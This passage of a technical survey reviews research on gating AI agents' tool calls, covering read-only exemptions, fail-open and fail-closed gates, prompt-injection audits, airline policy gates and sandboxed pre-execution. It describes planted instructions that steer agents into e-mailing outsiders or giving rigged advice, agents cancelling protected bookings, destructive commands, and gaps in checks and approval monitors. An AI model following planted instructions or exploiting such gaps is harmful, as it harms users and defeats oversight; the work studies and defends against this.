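Documents like these show how a maker intends its agent to behave, though sometimes the intention is unclear. Under GitLab's default table, the agent can read freely but needs approval to write or delete. GitLab also says that a tool with no rule at any level "defaults to Always Allow". Perhaps this covers only tools missing from the table, such as a new one that nobody has classified. If it covers all tools, it contradicts the table. Either way, a missing rule can remove the restriction, whereas a persistent error in the rule service leaves the agent with no tools. GitLab calls its handling of the error "fail-closed", but a forgotten rule is probably more common than such an error.

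An administrator can settle the question for one installation by requesting a harmless write with no rule in place. Documentation doesn't show how often users write careless allow rules, whether the software follows its stated order in every version, or how many harmful calls get through. Anthropic's figures on users' rules and flagged sessions partly answer these questions for one product, and the other four documents contain no measurements. Outside researchers can also test a released gate directly. *Ajar* (Sharma, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode by giving it calls that a task did not need and recording which ones it allowed.

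## Experiments on exempting read-only tools and on automated gates

Doron Shavit of the security company Silverfort measured what happens when an agent's local reads skip a check that its other calls must pass. The study, *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation*, is about prompt injection.

### A plan for each task and an audit of each call

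Shavit's gate compares tool calls with a plan. Before the agent starts, a language model reads the user's request and the tool catalog. It lists the tools the task should need, any argument values the request fixes, such as a named recipient, and any steps that must happen in order. The model receives no tool output, so planted text there cannot add a tool to the plan. The average plan lists about four of the 11 to 28 available tools.

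Ordinary code then audits each call in a few microseconds. It blocks a call if the tool is not in the plan or if an earlier step is still missing, and flags a call for review if the arguments break one of the plan's limits. In one example, a user asks who else is coming to a networking event and wants their e-mail addresses. The plan lists only calendar and contact lookups. The event's description contains a planted instruction to e-mail an outsider, and the agent follows it by calling `send_email`. The audit blocks that call and allows the lookups.

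The trouble is that plans leave things out. At least 15% of harmless tasks needed a tool that the plan had omitted, and many of the calls that the audit wrongly stopped only looked something up. Shavit therefore sorted the 69 tools of the AgentDojo benchmark by hand, using their descriptions:

- 44 local reads, which look up the user's own mail, calendar, files, chats, travel or bank data
- one external read, `get_webpage`, whose web address can carry data out
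- 24 tools that write something or act on the outside world

Only local reads skip the audit. An exempt read counts as a completed step of the plan, so later steps that depend on it can go ahead.

Shavit tested the design on AgentDojo's published logs of the May 2024 version of GPT-4o instead of running new agents. The logs cover 97 tasks, each run once without an attack, and 629 runs with a planted instruction. The attack succeeded in 300 of those 629 runs. Shavit used 21 tasks for development and the other 76 for the results, with three plans per task. Shavit counts an attack as successful if it worked in the log and the audit would not have flagged the malicious call.

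### What the exemption cost and saved

The table gives percentages for the 76 held-out tasks. A task counts as flagged if the audit flagged or blocked at least one of its calls.

| What the audit checks | Attack success, first malicious call | Attack success, harmful step | Harmless tasks flagged | Harmless tasks blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 45.7 | 45.7 | – | – |
| the plan's tools | 10.2 | 9.6 | 16.2 | 16.2 |
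| the same, local reads exempt | 17.8 | 9.6 | 8.8 | 8.8 |
| tools and arguments | 5.5 | 4.3 | 32.9 | 16.2 |
| the same, local reads exempt | 13.4 | 4.3 | 25.4 | 8.8 |
| everything, including order | 3.3 | 2.0 | 40.4 | 31.1 |
| the same, local reads exempt | 11.4 | 2.0 | 31.6 | 23.2 |
| the same, `get_webpage` exempt too | 14.9 | 5.8 | 26.8 | 17.5 |

The full audit cuts attack success from 45.7% to 3.3%, but it interferes with two harmless tasks in five. Most of the protection comes from the list of tools. Checking the order of steps adds little protection and nearly doubles the share of harmless tasks that the audit blocks.

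The table has two columns for attack success because an attack often begins with a lookup. For example, the agent might search the user's mailbox and then send what it found. Local reads made up 22% of the first malicious calls that the full audit flagged. When they are exempt, the audit no longer stops those attacks at the first call, and attack success measured there rises from 3.3% to 11.4%. But the attacker gains nothing from the search until the agent sends the result, and the audit still judges that call. After seeing the results, Shavit therefore added a second measure, which counts success at the harmful step, the first malicious call that is not a local read.

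Exempting local reads made no difference at the harmful step. For an audit that checks only the tool list, the figures with and without the exemption have to match, because the measure ignores local reads and the exemption changes the verdict only on local reads. For the full audit they could have differed, because an exempt read can unlock later steps of the plan, so the match there is mildly reassuring.

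The experiment is more informative about the exemption's benefit. When both tools and arguments were checked, exempting local reads cut the share of harmless tasks blocked from 16.2% to 8.8%, and 4.3% of attacks succeeded. Shavit considers this the best combination. However, that 4.3% is based on the assumption that flagged calls, like blocked ones, don't run, and in a quarter of harmless tasks the audit still flags calls that somebody has to review.

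Shavit used a second language model to review flagged calls, giving it the request, the plan and the earlier calls but no tool output. If the model fails or returns an unreadable answer, the flag stays. The model cleared 7 of 28 flagged harmless calls and none of 226 harmful ones, taking about 3.6 seconds per call. This lowered the share of harmless tasks flagged from 27.6% to 21.1% in the one set of plans tested.

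Also exempting `get_webpage`, an external read and one of 69 tools, raised attack success at the harmful step from 2.0% to 5.8%. The exemption would reduce false alarms, since `get_webpage` accounted for 12 of the 73 harmless calls that the full audit flagged in one set of plans. But the increase in attack success supports go-steer's decision to withdraw the exemption for `fetch_url`.

### Whether a read does no harm by itself

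The harmful-step measure assumes that a read does no harm until the agent writes or sends something. This mostly holds in AgentDojo, where only two successful attacks on the held-out tasks had no labelled write or outward call. Shavit counted both as not stopped. But the assumption holds partly because of which attacks the benchmark contains. Shavit acknowledges that an attack leaking data through reads alone would get past the exemption.

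An agent can also cause harm through its answer to the user. *DRIFT* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar exemption, automatically allowing reads outside the plan but requiring other unplanned calls to fit the user's intent. In one of the paper's examples, a planted instruction tells the agent to recommend a particular hotel. The agent follows it without calling a tool that writes or sends anything, and the user gets bad advice. Gating the read would rarely help, since the agent probably had to read hotel listings anyway. *DRIFT* instead uses a model to remove such instructions from tool results before the agent's next step.

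Some reads are also more sensitive than others. *NetInjectBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that run computer networks, classes fetching logs as a low-risk read and inspecting the network's internal structure as a sensitive one. Shavit's label for local reads does not distinguish between sensitive and low-risk reads. An exemption for `read_file` covers a file of passwords as well as a shopping list, so the eight-tool agent needs its path rule.

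Exempting read-only tools is safer if the category excludes every tool that sends data out, whatever its name suggests. *ROPE* (Ma, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) defines the category this way. Its gate lets every read-only call pass. Before any other call, it checks sensitive arguments, such as a recipient or a web address. Most of these must come from the user's request, a source the user named or the user's own records. Ma and colleagues tested live agents on AgentDyn, a harder benchmark than AgentDojo, and attacks succeeded in 0.2–0.3% of cases with each of four models. Without a defense, the rate for one of those models, GPT-4o-mini, was 49.6%. The gate also reduced the share of ordinary tasks GPT-4o-mini completed from 46.7% to 36.7%.

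This shows that a gate can exempt every read and still stop nearly all the attacks in a benchmark. Ma and colleagues did not run a version that checked reads, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of the exemption. Their proof that untrusted values cannot reach the arguments restricted by source also assumes a complete table of state-changing tools and sensitive arguments, so a mislabelled tool would undermine it much as it would undermine an invariant test. They did not study harm done through the agent's reply.

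### Replayed logs and a live pilot

Shavit did not test attacks that adapt to the audit, and such attacks can change a defense's ranking. When Ma and colleagues used software that revised each planted instruction against the running defense, *ROPE*'s results barely changed, but attack success against *DRIFT* rose from 7.1% to 28.5% on one model, Qwen3-235B. Like Shavit's audit, *DRIFT* builds a plan from the user's request, but it uses a language model to judge departures from the plan, whereas the audit uses fixed code. The audit might therefore resist such attacks better, though nobody has tested this.

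Replaying logs overstates security because it treats an attack as over once the audit stops a call, although a running agent might find another route. It also counts a harmless task as lost when the agent might have completed it in another way. A simpler defense that comes with AgentDojo, in which a model picks the relevant tools before the agent starts, let 6.5% of attacks succeed in actual runs and did not reduce the share of ordinary tasks completed. Shavit does not claim to have outperformed this defense.

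The model in the logs is also more than two years old. Shavit ran a live pilot with a newer model, GPT-5.2, and no defense. The model read the planted instruction in all 20 runs but never followed it. Shavit did not run the defended version because the audit would have had nothing to prevent. With only 20 runs, the true rate could still be as high as about one in seven, but the 45.7% clearly applies to an older kind of agent. The reduction in needless blocks may carry over better, since plans will still omit lookups whichever model makes the calls.

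Shavit's employer sells security products, so an independent repeat would be useful. The study does report results unfavorable to its own design, though, including the failure of a component meant to detect account takeovers.

### Four gates on an airline's bookings

Agents also break rules without any attacker. In τ²-bench's airline tasks, the tools accept any well-formed request, and the rules about refunds and changes exist only in a document the model is supposed to follow. If the model asks the tool to cancel a booking that the rules protect, the tool cancels it and reports success. *Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026) found that 78% of GPT-4o-mini's observed failures on these tasks were of this kind, leaving the database wrong with no error message.

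They added four gates, each a short piece of code that inspects the booking records before a write:

- One refuses cancellations that the fare, timing, insurance or flight status rules out.
- One refuses baggage changes that get the price or the allowance wrong.
- One refuses any change to the number of passengers.
- One refuses a write to a record that the agent has not read during the session.

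Reads skip all four gates. This exemption is necessary for the last gate because the agent can satisfy it only by reading, just as it could satisfy mast's plan requirement only by recording a plan.

The gates raised the share of successful runs from 29.6% to 42.0%, based on 250 runs with the gates and 250 without. A repeat with new random seeds and 750 runs in each condition gave almost the same gain, from 30.8% to 43.1%. Most of the improvement came from the 26 of 50 tasks in which a gate refused something. GPT-5.2 also improved, from 61.2% to 71.6%, but Reddy and colleagues did not repeat that test, and the margin of error on the gain extends almost to zero. They wrote the gates and tested them on the same set of tasks, so the gain on unfamiliar tasks could be smaller. Some of the measured gain may also come from the reasons the gates give the agent for refusing.

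The gates differed widely in accuracy. Reddy and colleagues compared every refused call with a reference solution to the task. The cancellation gate was right all 161 times, but the baggage gate was right only 2 times out of 42. They also removed five candidate gates one at a time, which amounts to exempting the tools they covered, and success fell only when they removed the cancellation gate. By this measure, exempting baggage changes would have helped the agent finish its tasks, though it would also have allowed a few real violations. Exempting cancellations would have been a mistake. A team can audit its own gate's refusals in the same way before deciding what to exempt.

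The benchmark's retail shop is a useful comparison because its tools enforce many of the rules themselves and return an error when a request breaks one. Adding gates there did not improve the success rate, which went from 62.5% to 57.8% on eight tasks. That difference could be chance, and a bug in one of the gates explains much of the drop. A tool that refuses forbidden requests itself is a good candidate for exemption from a gate that repeats the same rule, since nobody can forget to connect a check that is part of the tool.

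### When a gate crashes

If one of these gates raises an error, the program records the error and lets the call run. Reddy and colleagues chose to fail open so that bugs in the gates would not add false refusals, which would have made it harder to tell whether the rules helped. This is a sensible choice for an experiment with simulated passengers.

An airline that also let calls through when a gate crashed would be taking a much greater risk, because its tools accept anything and no later check would catch a forbidden call. A forbidden cancellation would go through and look like a success to the agent, which is the failure the gates are meant to prevent. Gate code is most likely to crash on unusual bookings that its programmer did not foresee, and the model may well get the rules wrong on those same bookings. Reddy and colleagues describe their gates as a deterministic guarantee against known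 violations, but that guarantee holds only when the gate code runs without crashing.

If the gate failed closed, the same bug would make it refuse the request, which the agent could then pass to a human colleague. A customer who was entitled to the change would have to wait, but Saltzer and Schroeder argued that people soon notice a wrongful refusal.

A program can fail closed at some steps and open at others. *MetaPI* (2026), which builds prompt-injection tests out of existing agent benchmarks, includes its own version of *DRIFT*. This version denies every call if the planning step fails, and it treats an unknown tool as one that executes actions. If the step that removes planted instructions fails, it lets the text through. Letting the text through is defensible because the agent's next call still has to match the plan, whereas the airline's gates have no such later check.

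### Commands whose effects depend on other files

Suppose a user asks a coding agent to delete old build files and recompile, and the agent proposes `make clean && make`. The `make` program follows instructions in a project file called the Makefile, so `clean` can delete a folder of build output in one project and the source code and its whole history in another. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) use this example in *Shall We Approve?* to argue that no check can distinguish the two cases using the command alone.

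Their system, Caper, runs the command before deciding whether to allow it. It first saves a snapshot of the agent's container, an isolated copy of the working environment. It then runs the command in the container with the network off and records what the command does. A program condenses the record into a short report of changed files, attempted connections and any passwords or keys that the command read. The report includes the reading of a password file even if nothing happens afterwards. A language model then compares the report with the user's request. If the model approves, Caper keeps the changes. Otherwise, it restores the snapshot and tells the agent why.

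Wu and colleagues tested this on projects from *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, in which an innocent-looking tool does its job but also destroys an unrelated file. They built 102 dangerous tasks and a safe version of each, with the same request and command but harmless code inside the tool.

| Who decides, and on what evidence | Dangerous tasks ending in harm | Safe twins blocked |
|---|---|---|
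| nobody | 71.6% | – |
| Claude Code's auto mode | 62.7% | 3.9% |
| YoloFS: the agent, after seeing its file changes | 35.3% | – |
| Caper's model, without the report | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| Caper's model, with predicted effects | 3.9% | 61.8% |
| Caper's model, with observed effects | 7.8% | 1.0% |

Wu and colleagues compared Caper with six existing systems. With the five that judge text, between 62.7% and 94.1% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm. The sixth, YoloFS, shows the agent what changed after each command and relies on the agent to undo the damage. Judging the text more strictly does not solve the problem. Without its report, Caper's model prevented much more harm than auto mode but also blocked most of the safe versions of the tasks.

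Wu and colleagues designed the tasks around a weakness that Caper addresses, and they ran auto mode with an OpenAI model as its classifier instead of Anthropic's. The 62.7% is therefore not comparable with the 17% miss rate that Anthropic reports for overeager actions. The gap was narrower on SABER, a set of 682 coding tasks with more varied dangers, where harm occurred in 6.7% of tasks under Caper and 14.8% under auto mode.

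A tool can be safely exempted by name only if its name and arguments determine what a call does. `read_file` qualifies because its code ships with the agent and its argument specifies the file it will open. `make` and `npm test` don't, because their effects depend on project files that the agent may have edited. Putting another text-based check behind such an exemption would add little. Auto mode blocked the harmful command in only 3.9% of the dangerous tasks, the same rate at which it blocked the harmless counterparts.

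Caper's method could also test the labels that an exemption list relies on. A build test could run every exempt tool on sample data under the same kind of recording, and fail if a tool labelled as a local read changed a file or tried to open a connection. The test would catch a mislabelled `fetch_url` without relying on anyone's description of the tool. Like Caper, it would observe only one execution.

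Running a call first and judging it afterwards works only if a program can undo the call's effects. Restoring a snapshot cannot recall an e-mail or reverse a payment, so a check on those calls has to finish before they run. Caper covers only shell commands, and its approvals take about three seconds, plus half a second for the snapshot and recording. That is fast enough for a build but slow for the hundreds of small reads in a long session, which exemptions were meant to speed up.

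## Studies of agent code and of people who approve actions

In most of the experiments, researchers tested gates they had built themselves, but an exemption in a released agent relies on whatever checks its developers wrote. Weng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Code Becomes an LLM Call*, examined such checks in 40 popular open-source agents, including Codex, Gemini CLI and OpenHands.

The study looked for every place where a program sends a request to a language model and acts on the reply, and found 496. These are model calls, not tool calls, though the model's reply may contain a tool call. A gate examines the reply before the program acts on it, so the study counts the gate as a check after the model call. Of the 40 programs, 27 had checks that approve a reply before use, such as Cline's requirement that the user approve tool calls.

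### Deriving checks without seeing the code

A missing check leaves no trace in the code, and people who read the code first tend to accept its omissions. Weng and colleagues therefore divided the work among four language-model agents, each of which saw only part of the material:

1. The first read the code around a model call and described what the call has to achieve. Every statement had to remain true if developers replaced the prompt, the parser and the existing checks.
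2. The second saw only that description. It worked out how the call could go wrong and which checks would prevent each failure. It kept a check only if some failure could happen without it, it rejected no legitimate reply, and no other check made it redundant.
3. The third saw only the code and listed the checks it contains, with line numbers.
4. The fourth compared the two lists. It judged whether the code met each expected check fully, met it partly, met it too late or too weakly, omitted it, or allowed what it forbids.

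Suppose a model chooses an agent's next tool, and the description requires the program to run only tools it has offered. The code is then expected to check the tool's name. If it confirms only that the reply contains a well-formed tool call, that check is missing.

Three of the researchers reviewed the agents' work and made 17,428 judgments in all. Those who reviewed the expected checks did not see the code either. They found that 48 of the descriptions revealed details of the code, but excluding these changed the share of unmet checks by less than one percentage point. The labels in an invariant test need to be independent of the exemption list in the same way. Expected checks are still judgments about what a program should do, and Weng and colleagues acknowledge that other analysts might choose slightly different checks.

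### Many checks, few complete sets

The code checked something both before and after the model call at 82% of the call sites, but met every expected check at only 5.3%. The median call site met a third of the expected checks. Among sites where the model's reply determines what the program does next, 5.8% met them all.

The 5.3% is a strict measure because a call site fails if it falls short on a single check. With four expected checks, about the typical number, a program that met each one 90% of the time would fail at a third of its call sites. The results for individual checks are more informative. The code failed to meet 63% of them, but it omitted only 15% entirely and met 39% in part. Developers had usually thought of the problem but covered only some values or conditions. Many programs check that a reply has the right form but not that the action it proposes is allowed.

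Programs with many model calls also count for more in the percentages. JARVIS, a research system from 2023, contributes 57 of the 496 call sites, while Codex contributes two. But all 40 programs had the problem, each leaving between 33% and 85% of its expected checks unmet.

In 130 cases, the code allows what the expected check forbids, and fail-open handling accounts for 44% of these. STORM, which writes encyclopedia-style articles, uses a model to check whether a topic is appropriate. The program looks only for a refusal and treats every other reply as approval. If it required explicit approval, an unclear reply would fail closed.

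Other checks apply only on the program's main path. SWE-agent, a coding agent, limits each reply to one action, but only one of its parsers (the components that interpret replies) enforces the limit. Weng and colleagues found 101 gaps of this kind in 28 programs. A tool whose later check has such a gap doesn't belong in the guarded class. A test that sends a forbidden call through the production loop should therefore cover every path a call can take.

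### Three checks that failed to protect

Gemini CLI has an optional check that asks a language model whether a proposed tool call complies with a security policy. In the version that Weng and colleagues examined, the check also returned "allow" when it failed to get a usable answer. Two guards later in the program would have refused the call if the check had reported an error, but they never triggered because it returned an ordinary approval instead.

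Taking the strictest verdict has the same weakness. It denies a call when a check raises an error, but it treats an "allow" that hides a failure the same as a real one. A check that fails should either pass on the error or return a denial.

According to Gemini CLI's *Policy engine*, the default rules generally allow read-only tools such as `read_file` and ask the user about file writes and shell commands. Suppose a company let reads skip the user's confirmation because it had turned on the policy check. Whenever that check failed, reads would have run without a verdict. A write would presumably still have gone to the user or, in an unattended run, been refused.

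Skyvern, an agent that operates a web browser, has a policy engine that decides whether to allow actions such as clicks. The engine correctly denied a click in all five of the study's test runs. But the code that carries out clicks never read the decision, and the click went ahead in four of them.

An exemption that relied on this policy would have lost all its protection. A test of the policy engine alone would have passed because the engine returned the correct decision, which is another reason to test the production loop. The developers could also prevent this fault by making the function that performs an action require an approval as an argument.

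The third fault was in Goose, a general-purpose assistant, which accepted the names of tools it had not offered to the model. Weng and colleagues mention this only briefly and do not describe its consequences. JARVIS had a similar fault, and a mistake by the model was enough to trigger it. In all five test runs, the model invented identifiers that happened to exist in the full catalog, and JARVIS accepted a tool outside the set of candidates.

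This fault matters most for exempt tools, because the gate would still check any other tool. A developer might exempt `search_text` but withhold it from sessions that handle customer records. If the loop accepts the name anyway, the search runs without going through the gate. The earlier pseudocode for default deny would have the same fault if its registry R held every installed tool. To avoid this, the loop should look up each name only among the tools it offered in that request.

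Weng and colleagues privately sent the programs' maintainers reports and patches for every fault they had managed to trigger, including Skyvern's. They do not say whether these included the Gemini CLI and Goose faults. They covered only one version of each program, so anyone who relies on one of these checks should test it in the version they run.

### Which gaps mattered, and what the patches stopped

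The researchers traced the 1,697 gaps by hand and found that 1,407 could do no harm, including 303 in which a validator or an independent check stopped the bad value. This is encouraging for exemptions, which depend on such checks, but removing a check could expose a fault that it had kept from doing harm.

In the other 290, a harmful value could reach code that would act on it. Adding the missing check would have blocked or narrowed the route in 114 of these. The table gives the figures for four kinds of gap relevant to gates.

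| Kind of gap | Found | Could lead to harm | Missing check would have helped |
|---|---|---|---|
| the program fails open | 146 | 23 | 1 |
| it doesn't confirm that the action was on offer | 138 | 26 | 23 |
| the check covers only some paths | 101 | 30 | 23 |
| the model has more authority than it needs | 90 | 15 | 10 |

Failing open was the most common of the four faults but almost never the decisive one, perhaps because it matters only when a check fails. A team with limited time might do better to start with unoffered actions and uncovered paths.

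The 114 gaps came from 60 underlying faults, of which 38 triggered in tests. In 15 of the other 22, the model refused to produce the harmful value or its provider's safeguards blocked it. An exemption that looks safe for this reason could become unsafe when the developer changes models. Most tests used a single substitute model, deepseek-v4-flash, so they show that a fault can trigger but not how often it would with a program's usual model.

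Weng and colleagues then wrote patches of 1 to 366 lines, which stopped the original test case for all 38 faults and closed 23 completely. Many of the remaining 15 needed a judgment about meaning that a fixed rule cannot make, a stronger sandbox, or infrastructure that a patch could not add. The researchers could run the existing unit tests for only 19 of the 38 faults. Those tests all passed, but it is less clear whether the patches would disrupt ordinary use.

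The study did not compare exempt tools with gated ones. Reading code can show that a check does not cover a call, but not how many calls take that route or how many of them are harmful. The results also may not apply to closed-source agents, whose code the researchers could not inspect.

### When the later check is a person

In these programs, 73% of the model outputs that steer a program or run as code go only to the program or to other models and never reach a person. When an exemption relies on a person's approval, its safety depends on how carefully that person reads the request.

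In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. They recruited the developers in August and September 2026 through social media, referrals and Prolific, a service that pays people to take part in research. Half used agents every day, and 79% used Claude Code. The developers reported how often they approved each of seven types of action without close review.

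Of the 203 developers, 64% often approved at least one type of action without close review. The share for any single type was much lower, ranging from 21% for reading secrets or other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet, external services or connected tools. The same developers probably account for much of the inattention. If each developer's habits were independent from one type to the next, about 81% would often approve at least one type without close review, rather than 64%, even if every type had the lowest rate of 21%.

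External reads such as `fetch_url` belong to the type that received the least scrutiny. In Shavit's experiment, exempting the one external read nearly tripled the success of attacks at the harmful step, so a designer should not count on a person to make up for that exemption. The low figure for secrets suggests that developers care what a read will open. Exempting `read_file` means treating all files alike unless another rule checks the path.

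Developers who gave their agents more autonomy also tended to approve actions with less scrutiny. The survey asked about autonomy in 11 activities, such as testing and planning, and about approval of seven types of action. In 48 of the 77 pairs of activity and action type, more autonomy had a weak to moderate correlation with more frequent approval without close review. These developers did not report using more safeguards. The same person may therefore write a long exemption list and barely read the prompts that remain.

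Among developers who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who reported none. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. This adjustment matters because heavy users might both hear of more incidents and approve more actions. Developers of safety-critical systems also reported less scrutiny than others for six of the seven types of action.

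Some exemptions rely on a person checking the result afterwards, as Claude Code's auto mode does for most edits inside a project. The survey gives mixed support for this. About half of the developers carefully reviewed most or all generated code, but half also agreed that they sometimes approved code they did not fully understand because rewriting it would take too long. Developers who reviewed code carefully were not clearly more attentive when approving actions. Among them, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others, and this difference could be due to chance.

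Respondents reported their own habits, and the sample was not random. The researchers kept 203 of 583 submissions. They excluded 251 because the respondents had finished too quickly, which may have removed some honest answers along with careless ones. Nearly two-thirds of the respondents lived in the United States.

The survey cannot show how often a person acting as the later check would miss a harmful action, because approving something without close review is not necessarily a mistake. The action may be familiar or harmless. The survey also had no questions about allowlists. A developer who has exempted every harmless command may see three prompts a day, all of them important, while another may see two hundred that hardly matter. Both could report that they often approve without close review, but the first would be taking a much greater risk.

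Wu and colleagues suggest testing whether people look less closely as the number of requests in a session grows. If they do, a longer exemption list could lead them to check the remaining prompts more carefully, as the usual argument about approval fatigue predicts. A trial could randomly assign developers exemption lists of different lengths and include a few requests they ought to refuse, much as Anthropic inserted dangerous commands into its paid testers' sessions. The share of those requests that developers refused under each list would measure the effect directly.
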